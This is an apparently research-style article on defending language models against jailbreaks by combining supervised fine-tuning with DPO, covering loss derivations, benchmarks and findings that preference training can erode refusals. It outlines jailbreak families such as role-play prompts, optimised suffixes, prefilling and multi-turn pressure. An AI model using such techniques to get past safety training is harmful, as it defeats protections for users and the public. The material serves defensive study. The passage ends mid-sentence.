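# Combining preference optimisation and supervised fine-tuning to defend language models against jailbreaks

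## Jailbreaks, supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. Late in training, developers teach such models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a fraud or a weapon. A jailbreak is a prompt that a person or a program writes to get a model to answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Much of the training to refuse uses two objectives. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of a given good answer to a prompt. Preference optimisation, most often in the form of direct preference optimisation (DPO), widens the gap in probability between a better answer and a worse one. Researchers combine the two because jailbreaks often still work on a model trained with only one of them.

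The harmful request itself need not change. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, give the example of a model that turns down a plain request for dangerous instructions but complies when the user asks for realistic fiction on the same subject. Most jailbreaks in the research literature belong to one of four families:

- Role-play framing gives the model a character or a scene in which its usual rules supposedly do not apply, as in the "Do Anything Now" prompts that users passed around online.
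- An optimised suffix is a string of tokens, often gibberish, that a search program appends to the request and adjusts until a harmful answer becomes likely.
- In a prefilling attack the attacker supplies the opening words of the answer, and the model carries on from there.
- Multi-turn pressure spreads the request over a conversation and wears down the refusal step by step.

*Snare* (2026), a paper on defences against suffix attacks, traces these attacks to an algorithm called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) and notes that suffixes transfer well in practice, whereas multi-turn attacks are slow and give inconsistent results. The four families are only a rough classification, though. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) searched the logs of real chatbot conversations and found about 105,000 uses of jailbreak tactics in some 17,000 prompts. These uses fell into roughly 5,700 clusters, and an average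 prompt combined six tactics. Training against a handful of known templates therefore covers little of what users try.

Developers can also place filters around a model. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, call these system-level defences and contrast them with model-level defences, such as SFT and DPO, which change the model itself. The two kinds complement each other, since a jailbroken model may help its user evade an output filter, for instance by writing the answer in code.

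### The two losses

A loss is a number that training tries to make small. For SFT, each example consists of a prompt $x$ and a target answer $y$, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big], \qquad \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with adjustable parameters $\theta$, $\mathcal{D}$ is the training data and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over it. The probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. Its logarithm is the sum of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens $y_t$, each conditional on the prompt and the earlier tokens $y_{<t}$. The loss reaches zero when the model gives the target answer with certainty. The formula contains no harmful answers, so a harmful answer becomes less likely only to the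 extent that the target answer takes probability away from it.

DPO puts the worse answer into the loss. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, define it on triples of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a dispreferred answer $y_l$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \rho_\theta(x,y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_\theta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

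The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model, usually from just before DPO begins. The log ratio $\rho_\theta(x,y)$ compares an answer's probability under the current model with its probability under that copy. DPO multiplies the difference between the two log ratios by a positive constant $\beta$, and the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ then turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. When $\beta$ is larger, a smaller departure from the reference model can lower the loss.

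At the start of training the model equals its reference copy, so both log ratios are zero and the DPO loss is $-\log \sigma(0) \approx 0.69$. With $\beta = 0.1$, if the log probability of the preferred answer rises by 5 and that of the dispreferred answer falls by 5, the gap between them grows by 10 and the loss drops to about 0.31. The loss drops by the same amount if the preferred answer's log probability falls by 10 and the dispreferred answer's falls by 20, because the gap still grows by 10. DPO can therefore reduce the loss while making the preferred answer much less likely, which is one way it can weaken refusals.

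Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older method, fits a separate reward model to people's comparisons of answers, then uses reinforcement learning to raise the reward, with a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for drifting from the reference model. DPO has the same objective but needs neither the separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. This is possible because, as Rafailov and colleagues showed, the best model for a reward $r$ satisfies $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The term $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt.

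### Preference pairs for safety and for helpfulness

In safety training, the preferred answer in a pair is usually a refusal. A model trained only on such pairs could do well by refusing everything, so developers may add pairs in which a helpful answer is preferred to a refusal. The table gives an illustrative pair of each kind and describes the harmful answer without writing it out.

| Purpose | Prompt | Preferred answer | Dispreferred answer |
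|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | A request to play a retired forger and teach the user to fake a neighbour's signature | "I can't help with forging someone's signature, even as part of a role-play." | An answer in character that explains the forgery |
| Helpfulness | "How can I kill a Python process?" | The command that ends the program, and how to find its process number | "I'm sorry, but I can't help with killing." |

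The second prompt adapts an example from *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), which contrasts killing a Python process with killing a person. The two requests use almost the same words, but the right answers differ.

Papers differ in where they get the answers for safety pairs. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) ran jailbreaks on the model they planned to train, used its unsafe answers as the dispreferred ones, and took the safe answers from two unrelated models. In *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) instead fine-tuned a copy of the model to comply with harmful requests and collected its answers.

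Preference data can be reused for SFT by keeping only the preferred answers, but a preferred answer is only better than the alternative and may still be poor. *WildTeaming at Scale* tested a model that had SFT on general instructions plus existing public safety data, much of it from preference datasets. The model gave harmful answers to 66.0 per cent of the plain harmful requests in one test, compared with 59.1 per cent for a model whose training data contained no refusals and 3.1 per cent for one trained with new data written for SFT. The paper suggests that the preferred answers were not good enough to imitate, but this remains a hypothesis because the datasets also differed in many other ways.

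### Ways to combine the objectives

SFT usually comes before DPO, and the SFT model serves as both the starting point and the reference model for DPO. Where no SFT model is available, Rafailov and colleagues make a reference model by supervised training on the preferred answers alone. Pant (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO*, applied the usual sequence to OPT-350M, a small model from Meta, with two passes of SFT over the preferred answers in a public dataset and then one pass of DPO over the pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues started with Llama and Qwen models whose developers had already used SFT and DPO, and gave them another round of DPO on jailbreaks.

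Developers can also apply both pressures in every training step, by adding the losses:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big].$$

The second part is an SFT loss on the preferred answer, weighted by $\lambda$. Setting $\lambda = 0$ leaves plain DPO. When DPO is run after SFT, its later steps can undo what SFT taught, but in the sum the SFT term keeps pushing up the probability of the preferred answer throughout training. Zhao and colleagues use a similar sum in their method, DOOR, which adds SFT on refusals to a term that lowers the probability of the harmful answer relative to the reference model. This term does not compare the harmful answer with the refusal.

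Developers can also combine different kinds of training data. To keep the model useful, they mix retain data, which are harmless prompts with good answers, into safety training. Zhao and colleagues give the retain data a separate SFT loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$, and minimise $\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$, where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ is the safety loss and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. The main training run in *WildTeaming at Scale* used only SFT, with a larger mix of 300,000 general examples and 200,000 safety examples. The safety examples were split equally among plain harmful requests, harmful jailbreaks, harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and harmless requests in the style of a jailbreak.

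A consistency term instead trains the model to behave the same way on related prompts, which is how *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) defines the whole class of methods. For jailbreaks, the related prompts are a plain request and the same request wrapped in jailbreak text. Irpan and colleagues use SFT to train the model to give the wrapped request the answer it gave to the plain one. An alternative version penalises differences between the model's internal activations on the two prompts. They also build DPO pairs from the same material, preferring the model's answer to the plain request over its answer to the wrapped one. All of these methods take their targets from the model itself, so nobody has to write refusals, but if the model mishandles the plain request, it has no good target to learn from.

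The methods so far use a fixed set of attack prompts during training. Another approach adds an attacker model that writes new jailbreaks as the defender learns to resist them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust LLM Alignment*, have the attacker reword each prompt several ways and score each rewording by how far it shifts the defender's probabilities from the preferred towards the dispreferred answer. The most and least effective rewordings form a preference pair for the attacker. The most effective one also replaces the original prompt in the defender's pair, and both models then take a DPO step. This loop only determines where the prompts come from, so a developer could also use a summed loss for the defender or mix in retain data.

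### Measuring attacks and needless refusals

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts that a judge counts as having obtained a harmful answer. The judge is a classifier or another language model. Mazeika and colleagues write it, for a harmful behaviour $b$ and $N$ attack prompts $x_1, \dots, x_N$, as

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i),\, b\big),$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the model's answer and $c$ is the judge, which returns 1 if the answer exhibits the behaviour and 0 if it does not.

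ASR depends heavily on $c$. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) counts an answer as compliance if it gives substantial help with the harmful request, even if it opens with an apology, and as a refusal if it opens with "Sure" but offers nothing useful. A judge that looked for stock phrases would get both cases wrong. Mazeika and colleagues found that, under such phrase-matching, the number of tokens the model may write can shift ASR by up to 30 per cent, and fixed it at 512. Human judgements are not a firm standard either. When Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues checked their judge against five human raters, it agreed with them on 77.67 per cent of the cases the raters felt able to decide, while the raters agreed with one another on 75.48 per cent. A difference of a few points between ASRs from two papers that use different judges and prompts is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

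A model that refused every prompt would have an ASR of zero but would be useless. The second measure is therefore over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request, often one that resembles a harmful one. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) applies the term whenever a model withholds a helpful answer although a safe and plausible one exists. Over-refusal test sets also have limits, partly because people disagree about which requests are harmless.

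Five benchmarks recur in the research on combined training:

| Benchmark | Source | What it measures | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Mazeika and colleagues | How often attacks draw harmful behaviour out of a model | 510 behaviours, 110 of them involving images |
| SORRY-Bench | Xie and colleagues | Whether a model refuses harmful instructions across many topics and phrasings | 440 instructions on 44 topics, each with 20 rewordings |
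| WildJailbreak | *WildTeaming at Scale* | ASR on harmful jailbreaks, and refusals of harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks | 2,000 harmful and 250 harmless test prompts, beside 262,000 training examples |
| XSTest | Röttger and colleagues | Refusals of harmless questions that share vocabulary with harmful ones | 250 harmless questions and 200 harmful contrasts |
| OR-Bench | Cui and colleagues | Over-refusal on a large scale | 80,000 harmless prompts, about 1,000 of them especially hard, and 600 harmful ones |

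### Kinds of evidence

The case for combining the objectives begins with gradient analysis, in which researchers use the formula of a loss to work out whether a training step raises or lowers the probability of each answer. They can find a flaw in an objective this way before training a model, but they cannot determine how large its effect will be in a trained model. To measure that, they train copies of one model on the same prompts and answers with different losses, so that a difference in ASR is probably due to the loss. The attacks in these comparisons are not adapted to the newly trained models.

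Experiments on paired prompts isolate the effect of the jailbreak text by varying it while keeping the request the same. They depend on the model handling the plain request well. Training against live attackers replaces the fixed list of attacks with either a model that writes prompts or a procedure that perturbs word embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents tokens. The defended model may still learn defences specific to the attacker it trained against, so attacks not used in training are a harder test. Tests on harmless requests apply to all these methods, because a fall in ASR may mean only that the model refuses more requests of every kind.

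## Why preference training alone can weaken refusals

Differentiating the DPO loss shows what a training step does to the two answers in a pair. Write $\Delta = \rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \rho_\theta(x,y_l)$ for the gap between their log ratios, so that the loss on one pair is $-\log \sigma(\beta\Delta)$. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(z)$ is $-\sigma(-z)$, and the reference model stays frozen, so a training step moves the parameters in the direction

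$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

Inside the brackets, one term raises the log probability of the preferred answer and the other lowers that of the dispreferred answer. The factor $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ multiplies both terms and shrinks as the gap $\Delta$ grows.

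### A push that fades

With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor starts at 0.5, when the model still equals its reference copy. It drops to 0.27 at a gap of 10, to 0.05 at a gap of 30 and below 0.01 at a gap of 50. Zhao and colleagues pointed out that once the refusal has gained $C$ more than the harmful answer, the factor is below $e^{-\beta C}$. When $C$ is large, DPO does little to make the refusal more likely, however likely or unlikely it is by then. Training can therefore nearly stop before the model refuses every time, even though that is the developer's goal.

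That gain can come almost entirely from the harmful answer. The log probability of a 300-token harmful answer falls by about 30 if each token becomes about 10 per cent less likely. The push towards the refusal is then a tenth as strong as at the start, even if the refusal has become no more likely. The model has also learned to avoid only one of the many ways of complying. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) describes a related imbalance caused by the logarithm in the loss. The same change in probability alters the loss more for a rare answer than for a common one, so the dispreferred answer has a growing influence on the loss as it becomes rarer.

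SFT has no such factor. Its gradient keeps a weight of 1 throughout, as does the refusal term in Zhao and colleagues' DOOR loss.

A fading training signal can leave refusals weaker than the developer intended. It cannot explain why a refusal would become less likely than it was before training, because the factor that shrinks the signal scales both terms of the gradient equally and never changes sign.

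### A lower loss with more compliance

Suppose a model has only three possible answers to a harmful request: refusal A, refusal B with different wording, and compliance. The training pair consists of refusal A as the preferred answer and refusal B as the dispreferred one, without compliance. The numbers below are invented.

| | Refusal A (preferred) | Refusal B (dispreferred) | Compliance | DPO loss at β = 0.1 |
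|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.693 |
| After training, if compliance gains | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.616 |
| After training, if refusal A gains | 0.851 | 0.085 | 0.063 | 0.616 |

In the middle row, the log ratio of refusal A is $\ln(0.30/0.60) = -0.69$ and that of refusal B is $\ln(0.03/0.30) = -2.30$. The gap is 1.61, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.161) = 0.616$. The loss has fallen, but the model now complies two times in three, up from one time in ten. The fading weight would not have prevented this, because the factor is still 0.46 at a gap of 1.61. The bottom row has the same loss because refusal A is again ten times as likely as refusal B.

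Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this effect likelihood displacement, in which the average log probability of the preferred answers falls during training even as the loss falls. Earlier papers had already reported that DPO often lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected answer. *Unintentional Unalignment* calls the displacement benign if the probability goes to answers about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. A shift to a new wording of the same refusal would be benign, so a fall in the preferred answer's probability does not by itself show that a model has become less safe.

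The loss formula permits both outcomes in the table, and training determines which one occurs. If each answer had its own freely adjustable score, DPO would raise the score of refusal A, lower that of refusal B by the same amount and leave the score of compliance unchanged, giving the result in the bottom row. The middle row occurs only if adjusting the scores of the two refusals also raises the score of compliance. This can happen in a language model because the same parameters produce the scores of all answers.

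### How embeddings redirect probability

A language model turns the text so far into a vector of numbers called the hidden embedding, $\mathbf{h}$. Every token $z$ in the vocabulary also has a vector, called its unembedding, $\mathbf{W}_z$. The model scores $z$ as the next token by the inner product $\langle \mathbf{W}_z, \mathbf{h}\rangle$, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities.

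Take a pair whose answers are one token each. A DPO step moves the hidden embedding of the prompt along the difference $\mathbf{W}_{y_w} - \mathbf{W}_{y_l}$. As Razin and colleagues show, the movement helps any other token $z$ in proportion to

$$\langle \mathbf{W}_z,\; \mathbf{W}_{y_w} - \mathbf{W}_{y_l}\rangle.$$

If the preferred token is "No" and the dispreferred one is "Never", subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" cancels much of what they share, presumably including their negative meaning. The difference may have little to do with "No". In Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, the part of the difference along the vector for "No" has length 0.16, and the part at right angles to it has length 3.14. A step in the direction of the difference can favour "Yes".

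To test this, Razin and colleagues trained three models with DPO for 100 steps on a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at the largest drop, averaged over runs. After five steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average. By step 25, however, most of the probability had moved to variants of "no" with a leading space or different capitalisation, which are separate tokens with the same meaning. Preference training can therefore favour the opposite answer even with one prompt and one-token answers, though in this case it did so for only part of the run.

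For answers of any length, let $\mathbf{g}_w$ and $\mathbf{g}_l$ be the gradients of the log probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred answers. A small DPO step on one pair changes the log probability of the preferred answer in proportion to

$$\|\mathbf{g}_w\|^2 - \langle \mathbf{g}_w, \mathbf{g}_l\rangle.$$

The first part is the direct push upwards on the preferred answer, and it is never negative. The second is the side effect of pushing the dispreferred answer down. The preferred answer loses probability when the side effect is larger, which requires the gradients to point in similar directions and $\mathbf{g}_l$ to be longer. Similarity alone is not enough, because the pushes would cancel exactly if the two answers were identical.

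These gradients are expensive to compute for every pair in a dataset. Razin and colleagues replace them with a score that needs only one pass of the model over the data, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

$$\text{CHES}_x(y_w, y_l) = \Big\langle \sum_{k=1}^{|y_w|} \mathbf{h}_{x,\,y_{w,<k}},\; \sum_{k'=1}^{|y_l|} \mathbf{h}_{x,\,y_{l,<k'}} \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_{k=1}^{|y_w|} \mathbf{h}_{x,\,y_{w,<k}} \Big\|^2 .$$

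Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer, and $\mathbf{h}_{x,\,y_{<k}}$ is the hidden embedding of the prompt followed by the first $k-1$ tokens of that answer. The formula sums the hidden embeddings along each answer, takes the inner product of the two sums and subtracts the squared length of the preferred answer's sum. It has the same form as the gradient expression but the opposite sign, so a higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred answer's probability.

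Razin and colleagues simplify the derivation by treating the hidden embedding of every piece of text as a parameter that training can adjust freely. In a real model, shared layers compute all the hidden embeddings, so an update that moves one also moves others. The exact expression also gives each pair of positions in the two answers its own coefficient between −2 and 2, whereas CHES sets them all to 1. In the models and datasets the researchers examined, over 69 per cent of the coefficients were positive on average.

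The score predicted these losses well despite the shortcuts. The team drew sets of 512 pairs at five levels of CHES from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and trained models on each set. Preferred answers lost more probability when the set's score was higher, and they gained probability on the lowest-scoring sets. Two simpler measures, the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other and the similarity of the final hidden embeddings, did not predict the losses.

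However, CHES partly measures length. Hidden embeddings of different answers nearly always have positive inner products, so a long dispreferred answer adds many positive terms to the score. This would be a problem in safety data, where a short refusal is often paired with a long harmful answer. For their safety experiment, Razin and colleagues therefore divided each answer's summed embeddings by the answer's length.

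### Refusal training that removed refusals

The experiment used unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench and two models that already refused most of them, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt, so the pairs were on-policy. A judge labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and a refusal was always preferred to a non-refusal. If both answers had the same label, a separate reward model picked the preferred one. For over 70 per cent of the prompts, both answers were refusals.

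The team then ran one pass of DPO with $\beta = 0.1$. The share of training prompts that Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, and the share for Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent. Refusals dropped by similar amounts on held-out prompts. The training data contained no harmless requests, so a trade-off with helpfulness cannot explain the drop.

The damage also took only about a dozen updates, in a single pass over about 370 training prompts in batches of 32. The team had tried several learning rates, which set the size of each update, and kept the largest one at which the loss still fell. A smaller rate might have done less harm in one pass. A developer watching only the loss would have had no warning of the damage.

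Preference pairs of two refusals tended to have higher length-normalised CHES scores than pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal, and pairs of two non-refusals also scored high. Training only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two non-refusals, reduced refusals about as much as training on the full set. With two non-refusals, the model learns to prefer one way of complying over another, and nothing in the pair favours refusing.

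Razin and colleagues compared three remedies:

| Remedy | Effect on refusals | What complicates the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Add an SFT term on the preferred answers | Prevented the drop | They chose the weight λ for each model by its refusal rate on the training prompts |
| Keep only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores | Raised refusals more than the SFT term did | Only about 18 pairs remained |
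| Use pairs of a human-labelled refusal and a human-labelled non-refusal | No drop, and the preferred answers became more likely | The learning rate was a fifth of that in the original run |

The SFT term works because it adds $\lambda\|\mathbf{g}_w\|^2$, which is never negative, to the rate at which the preferred answer's log probability changes. Pushing the dispreferred answer down can also lower the preferred answer's probability, and a large enough $\lambda$ can outweigh this effect. The term does not improve the preference pairs, and if neither answer in a pair is a refusal, it trains the model to imitate compliance.

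Filtering had the larger effect in this experiment. Training on 18 pairs instead of 370 also means much less training, but that alone would not have raised refusals above their starting level, as happened here. Keeping up to 15 per cent of the pairs gave similar results, but refusals fell again when more were kept. Most of the dataset was therefore unsuitable for plain DPO. The result for the human-labelled pairs is harder to interpret, since smaller updates would also have limited any harm.

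All these refusal rates are for harmful requests without any jailbreak text. They are still relevant to jailbreaks, because an attacker doesn't need one if the model complies with the plain request. But they don't measure how well a model that keeps its refusals would resist an adversarial suffix or a role-play prompt.

### Later support and competing explanations

Later papers mostly accept that displacement happens but disagree about the cause. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also attributes it to similar answers. When two answers have nearly the same meaning, widening the gap between their probabilities often lowers both, and the model comes to favour answers outside the pair. The paper proposes multiplying the dispreferred answer's part of the loss by a number between 0 and 1, so that training pushes that answer down less strongly. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) says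 more cautiously that the findings of Razin and colleagues suggest pairs of similar answers "might contribute more than others".

Interference between prompts may add to the problem. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) finds that training on one pair also changes the probabilities of related answers in other pairs, and proposes this as a possible cause of displacement. Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-token answers, training on one pair can lower the probability of another pair's preferred answer, most clearly when the same token is preferred for one prompt and dispreferred for another. A similar overlap probably occurs in datasets full of pairs where both answers are refusals, because refusals start with a few stock phrases.

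A different account concerns the downward push alone. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) summarises an analysis by Ren and Sutherland, who found that lowering a dispreferred answer moves probability towards whichever token is already most likely. They call this the squeezing effect. If a model's most likely response to some request were compliance, squeezing would make compliance likelier still. Razin and colleagues object that squeezing cannot be the whole cause of displacement. In the simplified setting that Ren and Sutherland studied, answers are one token long and the hidden embedding stays fixed. The preferred answer's log probability then changes at a rate proportional to

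$$\big(1 - \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\,\|\mathbf{h}\|^2,$$

which is never negative, so the upward push on the preferred answer always offsets the squeezing. The proof does not exclude squeezing as a contributing cause in full models, where hidden embeddings move.

*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) recounts an argument that DPO inevitably makes the preferred answer less likely. It rests on an identity for answers that follow the reference model's own distribution:

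$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\,\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) \le 0.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how much two distributions differ and is never negative, so any change to the model lowers the average log probability of answers sampled from the reference model. Preferred answers roughly match such samples if the reference model has just had SFT on them, but they need not match in general. It is therefore too strong to say that preference training inevitably lowers their probability, and they gained probability in the low-CHES sets and in the human-labelled pairs. Displacement also doesn't require earlier SFT, since Razin and colleagues found it in models that had skipped that step.

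Two papers look for the cause of displacement in the training objective. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces it to the reward implied by DPO, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The paper argues that because DPO does not normalise this reward, the loss fails to account for the many answers that appear in no pair. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) examines the penalty for drifting from the reference model. This penalty is a function $f$ of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one. The paper proves that $f$ must have its minimum at a ratio of 1 or more to mitigate displacement. This condition is necessary but not known to be sufficient, and it applies to the optimal solution, not to how the model changes during training.

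These accounts are compatible with the one based on embeddings. In the three-answer example, the probability of compliance can rise because the loss does not constrain it, and the embeddings determine whether a given step raises it. A better objective would remove the first condition, and better pairs would remove the second.

The evidence for filtering out similar pairs in general is weaker. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) applied CHES filtering to UltraFeedback and measured overall performance instead of refusals. On one measure, plain DPO scored 9.37 when trained on all pairs, 8.13 on the 90 per cent that CHES favoured, and 6.16 on the half it favoured. Pairs that displace probability can evidently still teach something useful. This is consistent with the SORRY-Bench result, because most questions have many acceptable answers and displacement from one to another does little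 harm, whereas a model that moves from a refusal to its most likely alternative may comply.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes that DPO's results depend mainly on the quality of the preferred answers, and that greater contrast between the two answers helps largely because it comes with better preferred answers. This raises another doubt about the human-labelled pairs, whose refusals came from a range of models and may simply have been better. Razin and colleagues' filtering test is less open to this doubt because its pairs came from the original dataset.

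### From one gradient step to a full training run

Gradient analysis can expose a flaw in a loss and rank training pairs by how much they contribute to that flaw. The CHES ranking held up in training runs of real models, which a derivation with freely adjustable embeddings could not guarantee. However, Razin and colleagues' theory covers only the instantaneous change under very small steps of plain gradient descent. Their experiments used RMSProp, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's updates, and ran for many steps, during which the embeddings kept changing and so did the direction of the next step. The brief rise of "Yes" in OLMo-1B shows how much the first few steps can differ from the end of a run.

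The theory also explains less about where the lost probability goes. For one-token answers, the inner products show which answers gain probability. For longer answers, the signs of the coefficients vary, and Razin and colleagues say it is hard to describe in general which answers gain. Their evidence that harmful answers gain probability comes from training models and judging what the models wrote.

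A good training loss cannot replace such a test. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports three failed attempts to restore refusals with DPO in a small Brazilian-Portuguese model project. In one attempt, the training metrics were nearly perfect, yet the model refused none of 16 held-out harmful requests. The paper explains that DPO's metrics compare the probabilities of two given texts, whereas a model writing freely must first choose an opening token. If it starts by complying, a large probability gap between the two training answers does not help. Sixteen prompts is a small sample, and this model failed to gain refusals rather than losing them, but the case shows the same mismatch between the loss and the model's answers.

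The gradient also does not imply that DPO usually weakens refusals, and Razin and colleagues do not claim that it does. Llama-3-8B-Instruct is a counterexample. Meta used DPO in developing it, and it refused about three quarters of the unsafe prompts before Razin and colleagues trained it further.

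## Adding a supervised term to the preference loss

In Razin and colleagues' experiment, an SFT term with weight $\lambda$ kept refusals from collapsing under DPO. Write $w = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ for the weight that DPO gives a pair whose log ratios differ by $\Delta$. A training step on the summed loss then moves the parameters in the direction

$$(w + \lambda)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \;-\; w\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x).$$

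DPO pushes the refusal's probability up and the rejected response's probability down with equal weight. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) calls these pushes positive and negative learning. The SFT term adds a weight of $\lambda$ to the upward push only, and this added weight doesn't shrink as the gap grows. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's weight falls from 0.05 at the start to about 0.005 at a gap of 30. With $\lambda = 0.1$ added, the weight on the refusal falls only from 0.15 to 0.105. The push towards the refusal then fades only as the refusal becomes nearly certain, because the gradient of its log probability shrinks.

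In the notation of the gradient analysis, the preferred answer gains probability on a small step if

$$\lambda > w\left(\frac{\langle \mathbf{g}_w, \mathbf{g}_l\rangle}{\|\mathbf{g}_w\|^2} - 1\right).$$

If the fraction is 3, for instance, $\lambda$ must exceed $2w$, which is 0.1 at the start of training when $\beta = 0.1$. The required $\lambda$ falls as DPO's weight $w$ shrinks, unless the fraction grows faster.

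The three-answer example shows the effect on the loss. Plain DPO gave the same loss to a model that had moved towards compliance and to one that had moved towards refusal A. The SFT term separates them:

| | DPO loss | SFT loss on refusal A | Sum at λ = 0.1 | Sum at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.693 | 0.511 | 0.744 | 0.949 |
| After training, if compliance gains | 0.616 | 1.204 | 0.736 | 1.218 |
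| After training, if refusal A gains | 0.616 | 0.161 | 0.632 | 0.697 |

In the move towards compliance, the DPO loss falls by 0.077 and the SFT loss rises by 0.693. The combined loss therefore rises when $\lambda$ exceeds $0.077/0.693 \approx 0.11$. At $\lambda = 0.1$, this move still lowers the combined loss slightly, although the good move lowers it much more.

The threshold depends on $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.5$, the same move lowers the DPO loss by 0.32, so $\lambda$ has to exceed about 0.47 to outweigh that reduction. A $\lambda$ that worked in one training run may therefore be too small in another with a larger $\beta$.

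### How large λ should be

A very large $\lambda$ in effect reduces the combined loss to SFT. At $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the SFT term starts with twenty times the weight of the DPO term, so lowering the probability of the harmful answer becomes a minor part of training. The model then mostly learns to imitate particular refusals, the weakness of SFT that preference training was supposed to fix.

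In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024), Pang and colleagues observed this weakness on mathematics problems. When they ran SFT on correct solutions alone, the log probabilities of the rejected solutions also rose, almost to the level of the correct ones. Rejected solutions presumably share much of their wording with correct ones. Refusals have less in common with detailed harmful answers, so SFT on refusals may not raise the log probabilities of harmful answers in the same way.

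A large $\lambda$ also makes the quality of the preferred answers matter more, because the SFT term trains the model to reproduce them word for word. Stiff or badly worded refusals do little harm in DPO, which only requires them to be better than the rejected answers.

To choose $\lambda$ for training on refusal data, Razin and colleagues tried 0.01, 0.1 and 1 with three random seeds each, and kept the value with the highest average refusal rate on the training prompts. This was 0.1 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 1 for Gemma-2B-IT. They also tuned $\lambda$ for IPO, which applies a different loss function to the same gap. The IPO loss has a much larger scale, so small values of $\lambda$ had no noticeable effect, and the best value for both models was 1,000.

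For Gemma-2B-IT and for both IPO runs, the best value of $\lambda$ was the largest one tried, so a larger one might have scored higher. The test also did not penalise an excessive $\lambda$, because a model that refused everything would have scored highest. These values are therefore a poor guide for a developer who also wants the model to answer harmless requests.

The same experiment includes a case of benign displacement:

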